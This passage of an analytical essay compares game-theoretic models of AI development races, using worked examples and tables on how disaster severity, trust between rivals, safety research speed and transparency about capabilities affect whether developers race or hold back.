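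In a worked example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A profit stream that starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate is worth 1/(r + hazard − growth rate). When both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 and there is no hazard, so each firm's profits are worth 1/2.5, or 0.4. When both race from the threshold, profits grow at 1 and are worth 1/(2 + hazard).

| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which patterns are equilibria |
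|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | racing |
| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, a firm at the threshold can secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does, so it will not accept 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh also considered strategies that depend on everything the firms have done so far, including threats and promises. They proved that below the lower cutoff, even these strategies cannot prevent a permanent race if firms discount the future heavily enough, which in this example means r above 4.7.

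At a hazard of 0.75, both firms would be better off pacing, but always racing is still an equilibrium because slowing alone reduces a firm's profit growth more than slowing together. When both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety, the growth rate of each firm's profits falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. When the leader slows alone, its growth rate falls by 1, from 1 to 0, because the rival keeps taking profits away at the full rate. Slowing escapes the hazard in either case, and escaping a hazard of 0.75 is worth a fall of 0.5 but not a fall of 1.

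One of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples uses the same settings with an effective hazard of 0.9. For a firm at the threshold with a small lead, racing at once is worth 0.3448, while pacing until an always-racing rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396, so the firm races at once. At a constant hazard of 1.2, pacing first is worth about 0.322 and racing at once only 0.313, so the leader gains by slowing down temporarily even though it expects its rival to race forever.

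This applies only to a leader. A firm level with an always-racing rival is no safer if it slows down, because the rival then sets the gap. Tan's cancellation still holds for that firm, however high the hazard. Always racing is not an equilibrium in the top region because Fudenberg and Koh require a firm's strategy to be its best choice from every position the firms might reach, and a firm ahead at the threshold would prefer to slow down.

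A firm can exploit this by pausing and letting its rival take the lead. The rival then controls the danger alone, and it has a reason to wait because it also wants to avoid disaster. Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to set an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, when safety advances at more than half of full speed and firms discount the future enough.

In the middle region, restraint depends on what each firm expects of the other. Two firms can sustain it if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a firm that always races. Restraint also requires each firm to see the other's progress, so it is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

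Restraint can also come too late. If the firms are already far above the threshold, a pause means a long period without growth while the danger continues. At a hazard of 0.75, two level firms in the example would pause only if safety could catch up in the time racing would take to raise their profits by about 9 percent. At 1.2, they would wait about twice as long, until racing would have raised profits by 20 percent. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start.

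Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms lose less by keeping to the pace of safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.3 is enough to rule out the always-race equilibrium. If g falls to 0.25, the cutoffs rise to 0.75 and 1.5, and a permanent race is possible even at a hazard of 1.2.

The model takes g as given, so safety advances whether the firms race or pause. If racing drew researchers and computing power away from safety, g would fall when the firms most needed it to rise. The model also has only two firms, so a leader that waits never has to worry about a third. Neither firm can win outright, so one that falls behind loses some profit but can always catch up, unlike the loser in Tan's or Papenhausen's race.

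Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, so the risk needed for restraint is very high. Suppose racing would double a firm's profits every year if its rival stood still, the rival's progress cancels nine tenths of this growth when both race, and safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium once the risk of disaster reaches about 3.4 percent a year, but always racing remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches about 29 percent. Between those figures, the firms would do better to pace but might race anyway.

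Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they considered the harm to society. If a firm counted the disaster as ten times as bad as the loss of its future profits, both cutoffs would be a tenth as high, and a risk of about 3.4 percent a year would be enough to rule out a permanent race. Severity cancelled out in Tan's model, but it matters here because a firm that is ahead can lower the danger by slowing down.

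## Whether one developer's restraint changes the total danger

Fear of a disaster is a reason to hold back only if holding back makes the disaster less likely. A developer choosing between racing and pausing therefore faces this comparison:

gain from racing = gain in expected winnings − D × (chance of disaster if it races − chance of disaster if it pauses).

Severity multiplies the difference in brackets, which is how much the developer's own restraint would lower the total danger. This difference varies between models, which is largely why the predicted effect of fear varies too. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

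| Model | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player collective-risk game, loss risk 90% | 90 | 0 |
| Papenhausen, disaster probability 20% | 20 | 0 |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, equal states | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Tan, both systems 20% dangerous | not considered | 0 |
| Tan, own system 20% dangerous, rival's 30% | not considered | −10 |

In the last row, restraint makes a disaster more likely because a more dangerous system then faces less competition. In the third row, restraint helps a little even against a racing rival, because a careful state might still finish first.

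In a collective-risk dilemma of any size, the difference is the loss risk multiplied by the chance of being pivotal.

### Adding a belief about the rival

A developer seldom knows which column of the table it is in. Let q be the probability it assigns to the rival's racing. Neither Papenhausen nor Tan gives the formula below, which is a new extension of Papenhausen's build-or-pause table. It weights the two things the rival might do by q and 1 − q:

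gain from racing = q(1 − p)(W + L)/2 + (1 − q)[(1 − p)W − pD].

As before, W is the value of winning safely and L is the loss when a rival does.

Severity, D, appears only in the second part, where the rival pauses. Each extra unit of D reduces the gain from racing by (1 − q)p. If p is 20 percent, that reduction is 0.2 when the rival is certain to pause, 0.1 when the rival is equally likely to pause or race, and zero when the rival is certain to race. Tan's cancellation is the case where q is 1, and Papenhausen's crossover is the case where q is 0. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the rival.

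When W and L are 1 and p is 20 percent, the levels of trust worked out earlier make pausing the better choice if q is below 0.56 for D = 9, or below 0.96 for D = 99. Making the disaster eleven times as severe therefore leads developers whose q is between 0.56 and 0.96 to pause instead of race, but doesn't change what other developers do.

A higher disaster *probability*, by contrast, lowers the gain from racing at every value of q.

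The analysis so far assumes that only the first system can cause a disaster. Papenhausen points out in a comment on the post that the game changes if the loser's AI is also dangerous, and Roussel and colleagues list the same possibility among the limits of their model. Suppose each system has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total chance of disaster is then 20 percent if one developer builds and 36 percent if two do, so a developer that pauses lowers the total by 16 percentage points even though its rival races. With W and L equal to 1, the gain from racing against a rival that is certain to race becomes (1 − p)(1 − pD), which is negative once D exceeds 5. Above that level, each developer does better by pausing whatever it expects the other to do, so trust no longer matters.

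Abraham and colleagues mention a similar change to their model, in which two accelerating countries would create more risk than one. In the earlier example, where accelerating improves a country's prospects by 2.4, mutual acceleration stops being an equilibrium if the second country to accelerate adds more than 2.4 to the shared harm. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the technical question of whether the first powerful AI would prevent later ones from doing harm.

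### When severity adds to the motive to race

Suppose again that only the first system counts, but the developer thinks its rival's system would cause a disaster with probability p′, which is higher than its own p. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, so the danger is the average of p and p′. By joining a race that the rival is already running, the developer lowers the danger by (p′ − p)/2. If the rival would have paused, however, the developer creates a danger of p where there was none. Greater severity adds to the motive to race when

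q(p′ − p)/2 > (1 − q)p,

which is the same as q > 2p/(p + p′).

If p is 20 percent and p′ is 30 percent, q has to be above 80 percent. If p′ is 60 percent, q only has to be above 50 percent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two risks, so if a developer puts its own risk at 1 percent and its rival's at 9 percent, q only has to be above 20 percent. A person can hold that view while thinking both risks are small.

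The next table shows how likely the rival must be to race before racing is the better choice for the developer. The developer's own disaster probability is 20 percent, and W and L are both 1.

| Rival's disaster probability | D = 9 | D = 99 | D extremely large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 71% | never | never |
| 20% | above 56% | above 96% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | above 45% | above 77% | above 80% |
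| 60% | above 29% | above 48% | above 50% |

As the expected severity of a catastrophe rises, a developer that thinks its rival is more careful eventually stops racing altogether, but one that thinks its rival is more reckless has a limit beyond which no amount of severity will make it pause.

Severity can encourage racing even though the figures also rise from left to right in the last two rows. In those rows, a developer whose q is above the figure in the last column races at every level of severity. A worse disaster doesn't change its choice in this game, but it does increase its gain from racing. If a developer with a q of 90 percent thinks both systems are 20 percent dangerous, its gain from racing falls from 0.62 to −1.18 as D goes from 9 to 99. If it thinks the rival's system is 30 percent dangerous, the gain rises from 0.98 to 3.23. If racing also carried an extra penalty of 1, in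 money or in public anger, the developer with the 30 percent estimate would pause at the lower severity and race at the higher one.

The 80 percent figure assumes an even race, and the threshold falls as a developer's chance of finishing first rises. A developer with an 80 percent chance needs a q above 71 percent before severity adds to its motive to race, and one certain to finish first, like the first to deploy in Tan's model, needs a q above 67 percent. A developer with a 20 percent chance needs a q above 91 percent, because it probably can't stop the rival anyway. The argument for racing to keep AI out of careless hands is therefore more persuasive for a leader than for a company trying to catch up.

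Tan writes that those most worried about both catastrophe and their rivals' safeguards have the strongest incentive to race. That is right for a developer whose q is above the limit, but the same worry is a reason to wait when q is below it.

### Why both sides can believe it

A developer knows its own precautions in detail but its rival's only from the outside. It has also chosen precautions it considers adequate, while its rival has chosen different ones. Each can therefore sincerely believe it is the safer one, though at most one of them is.

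Tan reports three examples: Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk presented xAI as a correction to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman has described AGI led by the United States as a hedge against authoritarian versions. Altman's argument is partly about what a rival would do with a *safe* AI. That concern belongs in L in the formula, and it would be a reason to race even if no system could cause a disaster.

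Suppose each of two developers puts its own danger at 20 percent and the other's at 30 percent, when both are really at 25 percent. Each expects that joining the race will cut the danger from 30 to 25 percent. In fact the danger is 25 percent whether one or both race, so joining does not reduce it. If both were too optimistic about themselves and the true figure is 30 percent for each, the race is also more dangerous than either believes.

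A developer may sometimes be right to think itself safer than its rivals. Tan suggests that unequal spending on safety research could produce such a difference.

### Whether a race under way is different

Abraham and colleagues found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared harm from accelerating is large enough. Tan replies that their game describes the moment before a race begins, when each country can still choose its pace. In Tan's game, the race has already begun and the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred", so waiting leads to either a rival's supremacy or ruin.

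The two models agree where they overlap. In both Abraham and colleagues' payoff table and Tan's, the shared cost stops affecting a country's decision once the other country accelerates. The dispute is about whether q is close to 1 after a race has started. Tan assumes that it is, rather than deriving it.

Abraham and colleagues also model the race in rounds, with each country able to change its pace after seeing what the other did. In the earlier example with a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, ignoring any income before AGI, restraint is stable only at a shared cost above 2.4 if both countries commit to one pace. If the countries instead go slowly until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, a country that cheats gets one round's head start. AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.24. The country still bears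 the full shared cost, because the race it started continues until AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore stable at any shared cost above 0.24.

So restraint can be much easier because a race takes time, as long as each side can see the other's pace. This advantage shrinks as AGI approaches. If AGI were certain to arrive in the next round, neither side could respond to cheating, and the required cost would return to 2.4. The pressure to race is greatest in this situation, which is the one Tan has in mind. But even then, a shared cost above 2.4 would make restraint the better choice for a country that expected the other to hold back.

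*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides a more direct test. It models two firms that are already racing at full speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The danger comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both have stopped, and a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends no later than the point where the hazard equals the rate at which continuing alone would raise a firm's profits.

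This is because, past this point, a firm left racing alone would rather stop too. The first firm to stop therefore knows that its rival will follow, so its restraint removes the whole danger. Suppose pushing on raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, while the hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4. By their formula, both firms stop after about 2.3 years. If the hazard is twice as high throughout, they stop after about seven months.

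Fudenberg and Koh then allow for rivals like Tan's, who never stop whatever anyone else does. Each firm has some belief about how likely its rival is to be of this kind, which plays much the same part as q. In the example they use for their charts, with news of a stop taking two periods to arrive on average, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival would never stop | What rational firms do |
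|---|---|
| Above 91% | race until disaster, in every equilibrium |
| 83% to 91% | either stop at once or race until disaster |
| Below 83% | much less likely to race forever, in every equilibrium |

If the hazard doubles, the two limits rise to 98 and 93 percent, so greater danger again lets firms restrain themselves despite more suspicion. But these firms can keep their profits after stopping, while a developer that stops in Tan's race gets nothing if the rival deploys a safe AI. *Racing to Ruin* shows that a race in progress does not by itself make q equal to 1, but it doesn't show that a winner-take-all race would end the same way.

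Tan accepts part of this, writing that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would again consider whether deployment was worthwhile in itself. In the earlier example where deploying is worth −6, the leader would therefore wait.

### Where the suspicion comes from

Some people who expect a race argue that q must be high. Hunter Ash, whom Papenhausen quotes, imagines a rival building AGI in secret and switching it on, after which it would be too late to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy for the agreement to last. Both arguments are about whether a promise to pause would hold, not whether the people making it would want it to.

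*Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads a leading developer, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." Amodei, who heads another, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both meant what they said, they have the preferences of stag hunters with a high q.

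Suspicion can also grow without anyone intending harm. Abraham and colleagues refer to the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed in 1978. A country that arms itself for protection also threatens its neighbours, especially if they cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The neighbours then arm themselves, which seems to confirm the first country's fears.

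Computing power raises the same difficulty, since a developer can use the same chips for safety research or for training a stronger model. Suppose two developers each have a q of 50 percent and a D of 9, with p at 20 percent, so both are pausing. The first buys a large stock of chips in case the second breaks the pause. If this raises the second's q to 60 percent, the second starts racing, and the first then has good reason to race too. With a D of 99, the second would not start racing until its q reached 96 percent. Greater severity therefore lets the developers misread each other more without starting to race, provided neither thinks the other's system is more dangerous than its own. If each puts the other's danger at 30 percent, the threshold at a D of 99 falls to 77 percent.

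Roussel and colleagues cite another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, who wrote *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, for the case in which both pausing and racing are stable. The outcome then depends on trust and on how well each side can signal its intentions. A signal can lower q only if a developer that meant to race would have been unlikely to send it. Such a developer could easily announce a pause, so an announcement is weak evidence of restraint. Leaving expensive chips idle where a rival's inspectors can count them would be stronger evidence.

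The number of developers matters too, because q is really the chance that *at least one* rival races. If there are five rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to hold back, that chance is 41 percent. If each is 80 percent likely to hold back, it is 67 percent, which is above the 56 percent at which a developer with a D of 9 starts racing in the two-player game. (With several racers the developer would also be less likely to win, so the exact limit would differ.)

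Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named a related problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the decision rests with whoever judges the step most favourably, who is often the actor that has made the largest mistake. Tan applies the idea to developers who each hurry because they trust no one else with AGI.

The curse also limits the effect of a general rise in concern. Suppose D is 9, so that Papenhausen's crossover is at 10 percent. Four developers put the disaster probability at 20 percent and a fifth puts it at 5 percent. The fifth will build whatever the others do. If the other four know this, their q is 1 and severity no longer affects their decisions either, although the average estimate is 17 percent. Convincing the four that the probability is 40 percent would not help. It might help to convince all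 five that a disaster would be eleven times as severe, because the crossover would fall to 1 percent and even the fifth would then prefer to pause if the others did.

### When the prize grows with the danger

News that makes AI look more dangerous often makes it look more powerful too. If a new result convinces a developer that winning, losing and disaster all matter twice as much as it had thought, every term in the formula doubles. Its choice stays the same at any q, just as Papenhausen's crossover does. For example, if D is 9, p is 20 percent and the other two stakes are 1, the developer races only if q is above 56 percent, both before and after the doubling.

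Roussel and colleagues argue that, if other variables stay the same, a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public increasingly recognize how harmful losing control would be. Since they measure the harm from a disaster relative to the value of a safe win, a discovery that doubled both would not change their result. Surveys that record growing alarm about AI, but don't cover what people think it could do for whoever controls it, therefore can't show that developers have become more willing to pause.

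Abraham and colleagues' model treats the reward for arriving first and the shared loss as separate, though they acknowledge that the two may be linked. Doubling both also leaves their condition for restraint unchanged.

Higher stakes can push a developer from pausing to racing if racing carries a fixed loss that does not grow with the stakes. At a q of 60 percent, the developer in the example gains 0.08 by racing, or 0.16 if the stakes double. If racing also carries a fixed loss of 0.1, the developer pauses at the original stakes and races at the doubled ones. In Tan's model, the fixed loss is the cost of deployment. With that cost at 10 and a 20 percent danger, the race threshold is 12.5, so a developer that expects its rival to deploy does not go first for a prize of 10. If a breakthrough doubles both the prize and the severity, the developer goes first for the prize of 20, and it would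 do so no matter how much the severity had risen.

News that also raises the *probability* of disaster can instead discourage racing. If the stakes double and p rises from 20 to 30 percent, the developer with a q of 60 percent goes from gaining 0.08 by racing to losing 0.76, so it pauses even if racing costs nothing extra. An announcement that a new system is twice as capable might therefore encourage racing, while evidence that nobody can reliably control that system might discourage it.

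## Whether knowing more about rivals lowers or raises the danger

In several of the models above, restraint depends on each developer being able to see what the other is doing. An older model suggests that some knowledge of rivals is dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, found that teams racing to build AI take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. (A journal published the paper in 2016.)

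### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

The model has n teams. Each draws a capability c at random from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins every team.

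The number µ sets how much capability counts. If µ is 10, teams' capabilities can differ by up to 10, while abandoning every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, abandoning every precaution adds more to a team's score than any possible lead in capability.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity, which measures how bad a rival's safe success is for the team relative to a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of a firm with an enmity of 0.4, which regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1 the two are equally bad, and at 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

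Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams face the same decision and choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

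- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n and

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a capable team takes more precautions because it will probably win anyway. A weak team would seldom win if it were careful, so it gives up little by taking risks. The equilibrium is s = c/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

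If everyone knows everything, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which makes its expected payoff about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, which is zero when it has no lead.

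Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might draw gives the disaster probability. In the table, k stands for en − e + 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ is at least en |
| Its own capability | c/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ is above e |

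With an enmity of 1, these formulas give:

| | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 10 | 0 | 1.3% | 9.7% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is especially dangerous in the last row because the winner takes big risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable they both are. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when µ is large.

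### How severity enters

Armstrong and colleagues fix the payoffs from success and disaster at 1 and 0, so the severity of a disaster affects their results only through e. In the notation of Papenhausen's game, where winning is worth W, losing to a rival costs L and a disaster costs D,

e = (W + L)/(W + D).

Enmity is how much worse a rival's victory is than winning, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning. A more severe disaster therefore lowers enmity, even if the team's dislike of its rival doesn't change. The next table shows the disaster probability for two teams when µ, W and L are all 1.

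| Severity (D) | Enmity (e) | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 44% | 19% |
| 99 | 0.02 | 0 | 35% | 2% |

Fear of disaster makes the teams in this model safer, although people often cite the model as a warning about races. Enmity makes the teams reckless, and so does being close in capability when capabilities are public. In Tan's race, severity cancelled out because the danger was the same whoever deployed. Here, a team that cuts its precautions makes its own AI more dangerous, so a worse disaster gives it more reason to keep them. However, if the stakes of winning and losing grow along with the disaster, e stays the same and so does the danger.

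The fourth column falls slowly and never goes below one third. If a weak team took more care, it would often lose to an even weaker and less careful team, so it keeps taking risks to stay ahead. Tan's saviour premium rests on similar reasoning.

The table also shows that public knowledge is not always the worst case. At an enmity of 0.5 the danger is 42 percent when everyone's capability is public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 or less, the formulas make public knowledge the safer of the two as long as µ is below

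((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

This limit is 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5, 2.5 at 0.2 and 17 at 0.02. At an enmity of 1, public knowledge is never safer. The more the teams fear a disaster, the wider the range of races in which it is safer for them to know each other's capabilities.

Enmity can also fall for reasons unrelated to fear. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects and shared technology. Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, in which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. This makes losing matter less because the winner keeps a smaller share of the prize. If firms pledge half the prize to causes they value somewhat less than their own profits (an enmity of 0.4 towards the donations), Bova and colleagues' formula reduces an enmity of 1 between the firms to about 0.63. That lowers the danger in the first row from 67 to 49 percent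 when capabilities are public. They found that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous, and that firms rarely want to back out after learning one another's capabilities. However, the clause works only if a firm that becomes powerful enough to ignore it still keeps its promise.

### How much a small lead counts

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it to a version of the model with two states. The chance that a state wins is

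1/(1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows, the contest approaches the original model.

The next table uses their payoffs with an enmity of 0.9 and assumes that both states know both capabilities. The last two columns give the disaster probability.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead in score of 0.2 | Equal capabilities | Capabilities 1 apart |
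|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 73% | 56% | 10% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% | 9% |

Revealing capabilities can therefore lower or raise the danger. If the states discover that they are far apart, the leader has little need to cut corners on safety, and most of the remaining danger comes from the small chance that the laggard wins. If they discover that they are level, each has a strong reason to cut corners, unless luck matters so much that doing so hardly improves its chance of winning.

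Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the average danger across all the capabilities the states might have. When µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as private knowledge. The stakes in this comparison can be small. For the same µ and enmity, if the higher score always wins, the original formulas give a danger of about 49 percent with either public or private knowledge, and 20 percent if nobody knows anything. (For this extreme case, Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition under which public knowledge is riskier with a cube where the formulas give a square.)

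Luck also removes the minimum of one third, because states that don't mind who wins then take every precaution. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that, whatever the states know, worse disasters never make the race more dangerous on average and may make it safer. Fear of disaster helps less when only one state feels it, because a state whose rival cares less about disaster also takes fewer precautions itself.

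They illustrate the role of information with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviet Union had a real but narrow lead. The United States revived its delayed satellite program and reached orbit four months later.

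These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and measure risk loosely. The missile race mainly increased the number of missiles, which is different from carelessness in developing a technology. The missile case does show that a boast nobody can check is a poor substitute for knowledge, and so does the history of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb.

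Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the requirements were much clearer, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that speed then began to take priority over safety. They conclude that openness about capabilities helps early in a new field but becomes dangerous near the end of the race, when everyone knows what winning requires.

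### How long a rival can hide its progress

All these teams choose their precautions once. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time, so each needs information to tell whether its rival is still pacing. The paper considers firms that keep new systems to themselves for a fixed time before deploying them. During that delay, a firm cannot see whether its rival is still pacing.

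Both firms start at the safety threshold and pace, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety does. Each will race forever if it sees that the other has gone faster. A firm that cheats can therefore race until its rival sees it. If safety advances at half of full speed and the rival sees the cheating after a year, the cheater gains a lead worth six months of full-speed progress, and it keeps that lead if both race from then on.

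Their Proposition 4 uses the same two cutoffs as their main theorem on racing and pacing. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay is. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is. Between the cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.

That limit depends on the hazard. Take the earlier example in which racing would double a firm's profits every year if its rival stood still. If the firms also discount future profits at 10 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

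| Yearly risk of disaster once the firms pass the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| below 3.4% | none |
| 4% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 9 months |
| 10% | 2.7 years |
| above 29% | any |

Doubling the discount rate more than halves the three middle limits, because an impatient firm cares more about the early profits from cheating. Even at the higher rate, restraint can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. Racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so a delay within the limit makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

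The model assumes that a system earns nothing and poses no danger until its owner deploys it. If a system could cause a disaster while still inside the company, a long delay before deployment would hide that danger as well as the company's lead.

Slow news has a similar effect in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm decides when to stop for good. In Fudenberg and Koh's charted example, firms that know each other to be rational can race until disaster in equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive. If news arrives faster, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Doubling the hazard raises this threshold to 35 periods.

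When firms doubt each other's rationality, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can raise the danger before lowering it. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 92 percent chance that its rival would never stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, rational firms can still agree to stop at once. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm would rather keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm among developers who barely trust each other.

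### Position and conduct

Armstrong and colleagues' result, which looks like a warning against transparency, concerns a different kind of knowledge from Fudenberg and Koh's, which looks like an argument for it. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how far ahead or behind they are before making a single choice that nobody can respond to. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn whether a rival is keeping to an understanding while they can still respond.

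A small change to Armstrong's model shows how much it matters whether teams can see and match each other's safety cuts. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 that know their capabilities are equal. If each chooses its level of safety once, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Now suppose the teams know the same about each other's capability, but both begin with complete safety and can adjust it until the race ends. Each has an even chance of winning, so it expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that secretly cut its safety a little would win, and would expect nearly 1. But if its rival saw the cut in time and matched it, the team would again have an even chance of winning, now with a more dangerous AI, and would expect less than 0.5, so it would have no reason to cut.

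Emery-Xu and colleagues recognize this limit of their model, noting that when agreements are possible, information can make everyone better off by letting states base their actions on what the others do.

In practice, the same evidence often reveals both a company's competitive position and its conduct. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms detect cheating by watching each other's capabilities. An inspector who counts a company's chips learns both how strong it is and whether it is obeying a limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators, such as the research group METR, who work inside companies and track their unreleased systems. Such an evaluator could tell rivals whether a company was within the agreed limit and nothing else. That would expose a breach quickly without showing a laggard how close it was to the leader.

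*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommends something similar for tests of dangerous capabilities. The results tend to track a system's general ability, so competitors who read them may realize they are falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The paper suggests reporting only that a system has passed certain thresholds, which developers could set high to avoid revealing detail.

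Safety warnings carry the same risk. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) describes a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability and can warn the public. A warning helps others prepare defenses and shows a rival that the danger is real. But because advanced projects are more likely to produce such findings, the rival also infers that the laboratory may be ahead.

Ding's worked example separates the two effects of a warning. Before any warning, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up. If laboratories had to publish every finding of danger, learning that the danger was real would lower this payoff by 2.4, and learning that the laboratory issuing the warning was probably advanced would raise it by 4.8. The rival would then expect to gain 1 by speeding up, even though it was more worried about the danger than before.

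When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up. In the example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with proof of danger issue a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. If laboratories can also report confidentially to the people who build defenses, the rival speeds up after 8 percent of public warnings, and the share of laboratories that report rises to 31 percent among advanced laboratories and 33 percent among the others. The reduction in accident risk is small in both cases, but it grows more than sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points.

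Rewarding laboratories for issuing warnings can backfire. In Ding's example, if the reward is large enough and there is no confidential channel, the rival speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk on balance, because a laboratory that shares the danger and gains nothing else by warning would stay silent if it expected a warning to do more harm than good.

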